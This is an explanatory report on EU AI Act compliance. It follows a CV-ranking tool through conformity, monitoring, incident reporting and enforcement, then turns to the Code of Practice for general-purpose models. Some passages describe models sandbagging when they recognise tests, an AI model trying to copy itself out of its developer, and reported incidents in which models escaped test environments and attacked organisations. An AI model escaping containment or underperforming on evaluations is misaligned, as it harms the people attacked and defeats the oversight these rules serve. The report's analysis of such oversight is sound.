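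*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) presents TERE4AI, an open-source tool that produces a first draft of the requirements for an AI system. The tool reads the documentation and proposes facts about the system, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct these facts before a fixed set of rules determines the risk level. A language model then writes requirements for that system, citing the relevant provisions, and a second model checks them.

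The researchers tried it on a tool that ranks CVs and another that analyses medical images. It generated 126 requirements for the first and 124 for the second. Five AI ethics experts rated a random sample of 37, covering Articles 9 to 15:

| Question | Requirements that most experts rated favourably |
|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 37 of 37 |
| Is it complete? | 37 of 37 |
| Is it clear? | 35 of 37 |
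| Is it specific to the system? | 36 of 37 |

These results suggest that TERE4AI can follow the wording of the Act, but the experts were not lawyers. They judged each requirement against the provisions it cited and did not check whether the tool had overlooked other provisions. Several of the weaker requirements came from provisions that are optional or apply only under certain conditions. The automatic checker added little, because although it agreed with the experts' majority on correctness and completeness in every case, a program that approved everything would have done the same.

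The documentation had little detail. TERE4AI looks for 44 facts, and it could not fill in 38 of them for the CV tool and 39 for the medical tool. All five experts called the CV tool high-risk. Three also called the medical tool high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one could not tell.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues did not check the requirements against the systems' code, so a good rating shows only that a requirement is well written. The CV vendor could use such a tool to draft its requirement column but would still have to supply the evidence.

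### The declaration, the CE mark and registration

After completing its assessment, the vendor draws up the EU declaration of conformity required by Article 47. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, lists any harmonised standards used, and gives the name and position of the person who signs. It states that the system complies with the AI Act and, because the system processes personal data, with data protection law. The vendor must keep the declaration up to date and provide it in a language that authorities in each country of sale can easily understand.

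The vendor then affixes the CE mark. For software that customers receive only digitally, Article 48 allows a digital mark if they can easily find it in the interface or through a machine-readable code.

Article 49 also requires the vendor to register itself and the tool in the EU database before the first sale. The entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, so rejected applicants will be able to read the accuracy figures that employers receive. A city council must also register its use of the tool and include a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. The supermarket chain doesn't have to register because it is a private employer.

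The provider makes the declaration under its "sole responsibility", so it is answerable for the tool's compliance with all the Section 2 requirements, even when a fault originates in the supplier's model. The provider may be able to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, but it remains responsible to the authorities. The person who signs does so on the company's behalf, and national law determines whether they are also personally liable for a false statement.

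The signatory should therefore read the table of claims before signing and ask about every row without adequate evidence. The vendor's chief executive should not sign for the version with the 8-point gap, because that gap exceeds the company's own limit. Raising the limit to 10 points just before signing would make the row look acceptable, but a reviewer could discover the change by comparing the dates of the new limit and the test.

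## Monitoring, incidents, changes and inspections after release

The declaration of conformity describes the CV-ranking tool as the vendor tested it. After the sale, the supplier may update its model, employers may recruit for jobs the vendor never considered, and applicants may change how they write their CVs. Article 72 of the AI Act therefore requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life, so a vendor cannot comply by only waiting for complaints.

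The provider has to set out how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which belongs in the technical documentation. Lawmakers originally told the Commission to impose a template by February 2026. The European Union dropped that idea in its 2026 amendment, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to recruitment tools. The vendor will need a draft of its own well before then. It might look like this:

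| What the vendor watches | Source | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of qualified applicants missed | A quarterly sample that recruiters judge afresh | Above about 20.7% |
| Gap between men and women | The last four samples combined | Above 5 percentage points |
| Unannounced changes to the supplier's model | The same test CVs, scored daily | Any sudden shift in scores |
| Recruiters' behaviour | Logs | Recruiters stop opening low-ranked CVs |
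| Complaints | Employers and applicants | Any credible report of discrimination |

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For this tool, these could include the writing assistants that applicants use and any AI agent that acts on the rankings.

In practice, the vendor's duties on monitoring and incidents begin on 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the articles that impose these duties, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to recruitment tools until that date.

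### What employers must do

The vendor cannot see most of what happens in its customers' offices. Article 26, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, gives deployers duties that partly make up for this. An employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool and, where relevant, tell the provider what it finds.

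If an employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, the employer must suspend its use and, without undue delay, tell the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Both duties apply even if no one has been harmed yet.

Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, including when a tool ranks existing staff who apply for an internal vacancy. A public authority, such as a city council, must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it is not listed there.

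Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide monitoring data, and Article 26 does not clearly oblige an employer to hand over a sample of rejected CVs. The vendor should therefore include a requirement to provide the sample in its sales contract, along with the data protection terms needed for sharing CVs.

### Reconstructing a rejection

Suppose an applicant with ten years of relevant experience complains after a rejection. An investigator would need the logs to answer four questions:

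- Which versions of the tool, the model and the vendor's instructions scored the CV, and what was the shortlist cut-off that day?
- What facts did the software extract from the CV?
- What score and rank did it give the applicant?
- What did the recruiter see, open and decide?

The answers help locate the fault. If the software extracted only two of the applicant's five jobs, it misread the CV. If it extracted all five and still gave a low score, the problem is probably in the scoring. If it ranked the applicant third and the recruiter chose someone else, the tool may have had nothing to do with the rejection.

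If a log records only scores and ranks, an investigator cannot use it to distinguish the first two cases. The investigator also needs the original CV for comparison, so if an employer deletes CVs after three months but keeps logs for six, nobody can check the older logs. Whoever controls the logs has the duty to keep them, which is mainly the vendor if the vendor hosts the tool.

### An alarm for the miss rate

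Suppose the vendor has corrected the gap between men and women, and the version it sells still misses 140 of the 900 qualified applicants in its test set, or 15.6%. Each quarter, it checks 200 qualified applicants from its customers' real vacancies. Even if the tool is no worse, the result will vary by chance, with a standard error of:

√(0.1556 × 0.8444 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0256

The vendor sets its alarm two standard errors above the baseline, at 15.6% + 5.1% ≈ 20.7%, so 42 or more misses in a sample of 200 trigger it. One quarter, the recruiters find 46 misses (23%), which sets off the alarm. A tool still at its baseline would produce 46 or more misses in less than 0.5% of quarters, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

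The rule will sometimes raise a false alarm. A tool at its baseline would reach 42 misses in about 2.5% of quarters, or once in ten years. That rate is manageable, but if the vendor applied the same rule separately to 20 large customers, it should expect a false alarm every second quarter. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore all alarms.

The baseline is also an estimate from 900 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13.2% to 17.9%. If the tool's true miss rate had been 17.9% from the start, the alarm would sound in about 15% of quarters even though the tool had not become worse.

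The rule can also miss a real increase. If the true rate rose to 20%, the rule would detect it in only about 39% of quarters, although the chance of at least one alarm within a year would be about 86%. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms. An auditor should ask how the vendor chose its threshold, because false alarms burden the vendor while missed alarms harm applicants.

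An overall rate can stay level while the tool gets better for men and worse for women. If the 200 people are 110 men and 90 women, the gap between the two groups has to reach about 10 percentage points, twice the vendor's limit for release, before it exceeds two standard errors. Combining four quarters of data lowers that threshold to about 5 points but delays the warning.

### Finding the people the tool rejected

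Qualified applicants the system missed are hard to count because they are not on the shortlist. To estimate how many there are, the vendor has to repeat its original test method, in which two recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. If 25% of applicants are qualified, finding 200 of them requires about 800 applications and 1,600 readings. At three minutes per reading, this takes 80 hours every quarter.

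Rerunning the original test of 3,600 applications is much cheaper, since recruiters have already judged them. It shows whether the tool has changed but not whether the applicants or jobs have. The vendor can use it to investigate the 46 misses. If the result is also worse than before, something in the tool has changed, perhaps the supplier's model. If the result is the same, the vendor should look at the new applicants, the vacancies and the recruiters' judgements.

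Applicants can also expose errors. Under Article 86, a person can ask the employer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. Neither the request nor the complaint goes to the vendor, so the vendor should ask its customers to pass on what they learn.

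A quarterly check may come too late to help the 46 people. An employer can reopen an application while the vacancy is still open, so a smaller monthly check of rejected CVs would help more of them, even if it measured the miss rate less precisely.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For a recruitment tool, the most likely serious incident is discrimination that breaches EU equality law.

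Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. In any event, the following deadlines run from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

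A widespread infringement is, roughly, one that harms people in several member states. The CV vendor sells the same tool across the EU, so if an update made the tool discriminatory, the vendor could have two days to report the incident instead of 15.

The process has five steps:

1. An employer that identifies a serious incident immediately tells the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the vendor, it takes over the duty to report.
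2. The vendor preserves the logs, settings and software version. It must not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authority.
3. It reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If it does not yet have all the facts, it can file an incomplete report and finish it later.
4. It investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
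5. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days and notifies the Commission. In a case about fundamental rights, it also informs bodies such as the national equality authority.

An employer can stop the harm without destroying evidence by switching off the ranking and reading applications in the order they arrived.

These deadlines suit a crash or a power cut better than discrimination. A miss rate of 23% is not a serious incident in itself, because equality law does not forbid inaccurate tools. It may be one if most of the additional misses are women, but a court could take years to decide whether anyone broke the law. It is also unclear whether the vendor becomes "aware" when the alarm sounds or when its investigation confirms the cause. The article also mentions the deployer's awareness, so an employer that delays passing on a complaint might use up the vendor's reporting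 time. A cautious vendor would count from the alarm, file an initial report, and require its customers to notify it within a day.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reports, but the Commission published a draft for consultation only that September. A vendor should check for a final version before it settles its procedure.

Some providers report less under the Act because other laws already require them to report incidents. Under Article 73, for example, the company that makes the scan-reading software reports only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

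### When a change requires a new assessment

Correcting a fault usually means changing the tool. If the change is a "substantial modification", the tool needs a new conformity assessment, even if only an existing customer will use the new version.

The definition of a "substantial modification" covers unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, but it leaves some doubt about how certain a provider must be that compliance is affected. Article 3 refers to a change by which compliance "is affected", while Recital 128 refers to one that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the recital's wording, a provider would need a new assessment even if it did not yet know whether the change had affected compliance.

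Providers can avoid repeated assessments mainly by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. For other systems, the same result follows from the definition of a substantial modification. The vendor's plan has to be specific enough to test, because a plan that said only "We may improve the model" would exempt almost any change. A usable plan would name the data and method for retraining, and would allow a release only if the overall miss rate and the gap between men and women stay within stated limits.

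| Change to the CV-ranking tool | Planned? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the documented method, with results inside the limits | Yes | Within what the vendor assessed | No |
| Retraining on customers' past hiring decisions | No | May introduce old biases, and brings the rules on training data into play | Very probably |
| New base model from the supplier | Usually not | The old test results no longer describe the tool | Probably |
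| Ranking current staff for redundancy | No | Changes the intended purpose | Yes, even if the code stays the same |

The new base model is the hardest case. The vendor could include a replacement procedure in its first assessment, with the same bias, accuracy and security tests as for the original model, and then argue that it had planned the change. An inspector might reply that nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. The vendor's argument is stronger for a minor update from the same supplier than for a different model with unknown weaknesses. Since the CV vendor assesses its own tool, a new assessment mostly means repeating tests it should run anyway. It therefore has little to gain from a doubtful exemption, while a provider that needs a notified body has far more to gain.

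### Is it still the same system?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats these questions as a version of the old philosophical puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner replaces every plank. It proposes that an AI system stays the same as long as there is no change in its function, the set of commitments that define proper functioning (such as accuracy, fairness and explanations), or how well it fulfils them overall.

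The paper's main example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider points to the software's stable accuracy and insists it is the same system. Many clinicians disagree because the new explanations are useless to them. The clinicians are probably right by Ferrario's criteria, unless the provider had planned the changes, because the system's commitments are now different. A CV vendor that changed how its tool explains scores would face the same problem, even if the tool's miss rate stayed at 15.6%.

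Ferrario also suggests combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a single level, divided into a few broad bands. Small movements within a band would need no action, but crossing a boundary would prompt a new assessment. Providers would not have to reassess a system after every minor fluctuation, and they would find it harder to describe a series of small declines as routine.

The proposal does not fully fit the Act. In a combined score, high accuracy can make up for discrimination, but the Act requires a system to meet each requirement separately. A substantial modification, as the Act defines it, also involves a change to the system. If the CV-ranking tool gets worse only because applicants have started writing differently, the vendor must correct the problem but has not made a substantial modification. Ferrario offers the framework as a way to examine such decisions,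 not as a tested compliance procedure.

The framework may be more useful for comparing copies of a system at the same moment. Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act for making this comparison. The hospital's provider had licensed its software to twelve institutions. If one copy fails, someone has to decide whether the other eleven need the same correction. Ferrario's audit procedure compares the copies' intended purposes, then their commitments and metrics, then their current measured performance. If two copies differ at any of these steps, evidence about one does not apply to the other.

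The CV vendor could use this to decide which employers a test result applies to. Two employers with the same cut-off and similar vacancies can probably rely on the same test, but an employer with a much higher cut-off needs a separate one. The vendor should apply a looser standard when warning about a fault and alert every customer that might be affected, because an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed fault.

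### What inspectors may demand

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access, including remote access, to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for their work. For the CV vendor, that includes the 3,600 applications, or whatever part of them data protection law still allows the vendor to keep.

Source code has stronger protection. An authority must give reasons for requesting it and must need it to assess whether the system meets the Section 2 requirements. The authority must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. A vendor with poor documentation is therefore more likely to have to give the authority access to its code.

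Authorities also have general powers under the EU's market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, including the power to make unannounced visits and buy products under a cover identity. An inspector could sign up as an ordinary customer and test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

Much of the CV-ranking tool's behaviour comes from a model the vendor does not own. If an authority has tried and failed to get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. An equality body that finds the documents inconclusive can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the tool.

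Article 79 sets out what happens when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period of no more than 15 working days, or less if product law says so.
3. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
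4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must also take appropriate restrictive measures. If someone objects, the Commission decides.

Fifteen working days is very little time to correct a biased ranking, test it again and reassess it, so the vendor should prepare a fallback in advance. This could be an earlier version that passed its tests or a mode that shows applications without ranking them.

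Under Article 82, an authority can require action against a system that meets all the Act's requirements but still presents a risk. A company can also face action over formalities, such as a missing CE mark or an incorrect declaration, even if its system works well.

### Challenging a wrong classification

Article 80 sets out a separate procedure for systems that providers treat as exceptions to high-risk status. Inspectors can start with the EU database, where providers must register these systems. Suppose an inspector finds the vendor's CV reformatter there, then sees an advertisement for its new "key strengths" box. The authority would evaluate the product against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it found that the box evaluates applicants, it would order the vendor to meet the high-risk requirements within a set period.

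The article provides for fines when the provider does not comply in time or when it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. To tell an honest mistake from evasion, an inspector would probably look at what the provider knew when it classified the system. A dated assessment from before the first sale would help the provider, but an email proposing to call the system "formatting" to save the cost of testing would suggest evasion.

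### How large the fines can be

Article 99 caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | Cap for the CV vendor (€12 million turnover) | Cap for a large firm (€2 billion turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €840,000 | €140 million |
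| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | **€360,000** | **€60 million** |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €120,000 | €20 million |

The lower maximum fine also applies to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and how much, so a city council may face a smaller fine than a private employer, or no fine.

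These are maximums. Authorities must consider the number of people affected, whether the company acted deliberately, what it did to limit the harm and whether it reported the problem itself. The last two factors give the vendor a reason to report early.

The vendor's fine is capped at €360,000, close to the €319,000 that DIGITALEUROPE quoted as the upper estimate of a smaller company's initial compliance costs. A cynical vendor might therefore risk the fine instead of complying, but it could lose most of its sales if ordered to withdraw the tool, and rejected applicants could still sue.

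The list of breaches in Article 99(4) omits Articles 72 and 73, so the 3% cap does not directly cover a failure to monitor a system or report an incident. A provider that lacks proper procedures for monitoring or reporting breaches its duty to maintain a quality management system, which is on the list. If it has good procedures but fails to report one incident, the penalty may depend on national law.

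### The AI Office's powers over AI systems

The gap is narrower for systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a CV-ranking tool built by the developer of the underlying model. Under Article 75c, the Office can fine the providers of these systems for breaching any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). These providers also report serious incidents to the Office instead of national authorities.

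The European Union's 2026 amendment sets out the Office's powers in detail. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for the duration of an inspection. If national law requires a judge's permission for a visit, the Office must apply for it. The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain how the system works and preserve documents.

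A company under investigation can offer commitments. The Office may make them binding and close the case. Otherwise, the Office must share its preliminary findings with the company before finding a breach. It can impose daily penalties on a company that ignores an order, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For the firm with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day. The Office can also recover the cost of its work when it finds a breach. It must publish its decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

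National authorities can ask the Office to look into a system that the Office supervises, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. An applicant harmed by such a system can also complain directly to the Office. The Office's powers over developers of general-purpose models are separate.

### How ready national authorities are

Slow national preparations helped to delay the high-risk rules, but the 2026 amendment does not include the number of countries that were behind. At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, member states shared their experiences of market surveillance and of enforcing the bans, according to Uuk. At least some authorities are therefore active, but Uuk's account gives no figures for staff, budgets or inspections.

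Once appointed, an authority also needs staff who can do technical inspections. To check the vendor's bias test, an inspector has to understand sampling, obtain the data and perhaps run the tool. Authorities can get help from testing support structures that the Commission must designate, and they can carry out joint investigations with the AI Office's support. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, and these reports should eventually show which states enforce the rules.

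Weak enforcement in its home country may not protect the CV vendor, because any member state where it sells the tool can open a case, and a ban there can spread to the rest of the EU. Applicants benefit less from this, because a complaint about a local employer's use of the tool goes to their own national authority, even if that authority is poorly prepared.

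## Checking the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Office supervises the developer of the CV vendor's language model, although a national authority supervises the vendor itself. If the model is among the most capable on the market, its developer must also examine what the AI Act calls "systemic risks", such as the risk that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on these developers since 2 August 2026.

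### Why capability and computing power decide

The Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. A general-purpose model can write poems, screen CVs and search software for security holes, so the lawmakers chose to classify such models by capability instead. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* explains that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, reproduced in RGPD's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has such capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

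Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, and according to the recital, people may understand them better once a model is on the market. The amount of computation used in training is easier to estimate. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

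Engineers often estimate this figure as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk.

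The threshold is a rough substitute for capability and becomes outdated over time. In a July 2025 statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

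Developers assess these models and decide whether to release them, without needing the AI Office's approval. No notified body examines the models before release, and they carry no CE mark. A conformity assessment depends on an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

### What Article 55 and the Code require

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four duties for these developers. They must:

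- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The article is short, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories.

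A signatory first writes a **safety framework** describing how it will assess and address risks. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it, and reviews the framework at least once a year. In the framework, the signatory normally sets measurable tiers of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. An auditor can later compare these estimates with what happened.

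The **risk assessment** must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must look for others too. It tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

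Evaluators must work hard to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails a hacking test after one attempt with no tools may succeed with better instructions, more computing time and a code editor. The Code therefore calls for developers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Developers must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for an evaluation.

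The **model report** explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. It includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection helps because a developer choosing its own examples could leave out the worrying ones. Five samples are too few to reveal a rare failure, but the AI Office can ask for more.

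The developer should deliver the report by the time it releases the model. But if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim version without delay. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives all the test results.

For **security**, the developer must protect the model against at least two kinds of attacker. One is an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The other is an insider, which under the Code includes an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The Code's measures include sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. A developer is exempt from the security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone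 can already download.

**Incident reports** follow fixed deadlines, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

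The developer updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### When the developer can do without outside evaluators

Signatories must have the model tested both by their own staff and by qualified outside evaluators who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. While experts were still drafting the Code, the European think tank interface (2025) called mandatory outside assessment "fiercely contested". The final text contains two exceptions to the requirement.

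A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluators. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. An auditor should check what the call offered, because a developer that offered little time or access might attract no suitable applicants.

The developer can also skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other sign that it is more dangerous. The reference model can be one that went on sale before the Code's publication in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, as long as there is no other good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This exception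 spares a developer from retesting a smaller version of an old model, but it should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet.

After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The same "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

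### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

| Role | Task | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages the risks | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk assessments and challenge them | A chief risk officer |
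| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process works | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

A company with this arrangement is presumed to meet the Code's measure, as long as the arrangement suits its risks. The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development, since they would then be checking their own work. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) includes a checklist for assigning the roles.

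An organisation chart is weak evidence that the roles work, so an auditor could pick one release and ask what the risk officer objected to, who overruled the objection, and whether the board heard about it. The Code also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer who has to borrow computing time from the product team, for example, can't test a model independently.

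### What following the Code proves

A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Commission's text states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office can still find that a signatory tested its model badly or tolerated too much risk. Providers cannot yet rely on a presumption of conformity either, because the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026, as EPRS noted.

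A company that hasn't signed the Code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. It can borrow from the Code or from templates such as *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. As with quality management templates, an auditor should look for evidence that the company has followed the document.

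The Code also leaves each developer to set and justify its own risk tiers. Two signatories could test equally dangerous models, apply different limits and both conclude they may proceed. The AI Office can challenge either decision, but the Code gives it no common numerical limit to apply.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, it can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

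According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Office can test a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and, according to *Power to conduct evaluations*, can request access to source code.

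A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine from the Commission of up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly turnover worldwide, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The fines apply to intentional or negligent breaches, including supplying incorrect or misleading information or withholding access to a model.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did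 not name the recipients.

Two incidents that summer had made the subject urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said recalls were possible in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

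The Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and then sent both companies requests about these incidents, with questions on security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

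As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. The spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so neither company yet faced a formal finding.

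### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both incidents happened during testing and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap because, if a company never intended to release the model that escaped, the duties to test it and report incidents may never have begun.

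The argument for applying the Act relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the duties applied only after release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code also covers the whole life of a model, including development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope.

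The Commission's case would be strongest if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale, or if the company later released it, and weakest if the model was purely experimental. The Commission may therefore have to establish which model version was involved before it can settle the legal question.

### Do the strictest duties depend on companies' own statements?

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for instance about how much computing power they used and how their models performed in evaluations. The letter's supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament.

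The developer of a general-purpose model calculates the model's training compute itself, and an undercount could keep the model out of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class. The developer also chooses the tests, reports the scores and sets the limit for acceptable risk. An outsider who reads only the developer's report can check whether its reasoning is consistent, but not whether the developer left out a test that went badly.

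Defenders of the system can reply that companies must do more than make a declaration. The Code requires outside evaluators by default, and the AI Office receives reports that the public sees only in summary, if at all. The Office can check staff accounts against documents, test the model and fine a company for misleading answers. It has also launched a secure tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The incident requests show that the Office doesn't just accept what companies volunteer.

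These checks mostly help after the Office has a reason to investigate. They are less useful on the day of a release, when the developer has decided that its model is safe without needing anyone else to agree. The critics are therefore right about the release, although "self-declaration" understates what the Office can do later. The checks also depend on staff who can repeat difficult tests. The Code's chairs supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and wanted much higher pay for technical experts.

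### What it would take to check one published claim

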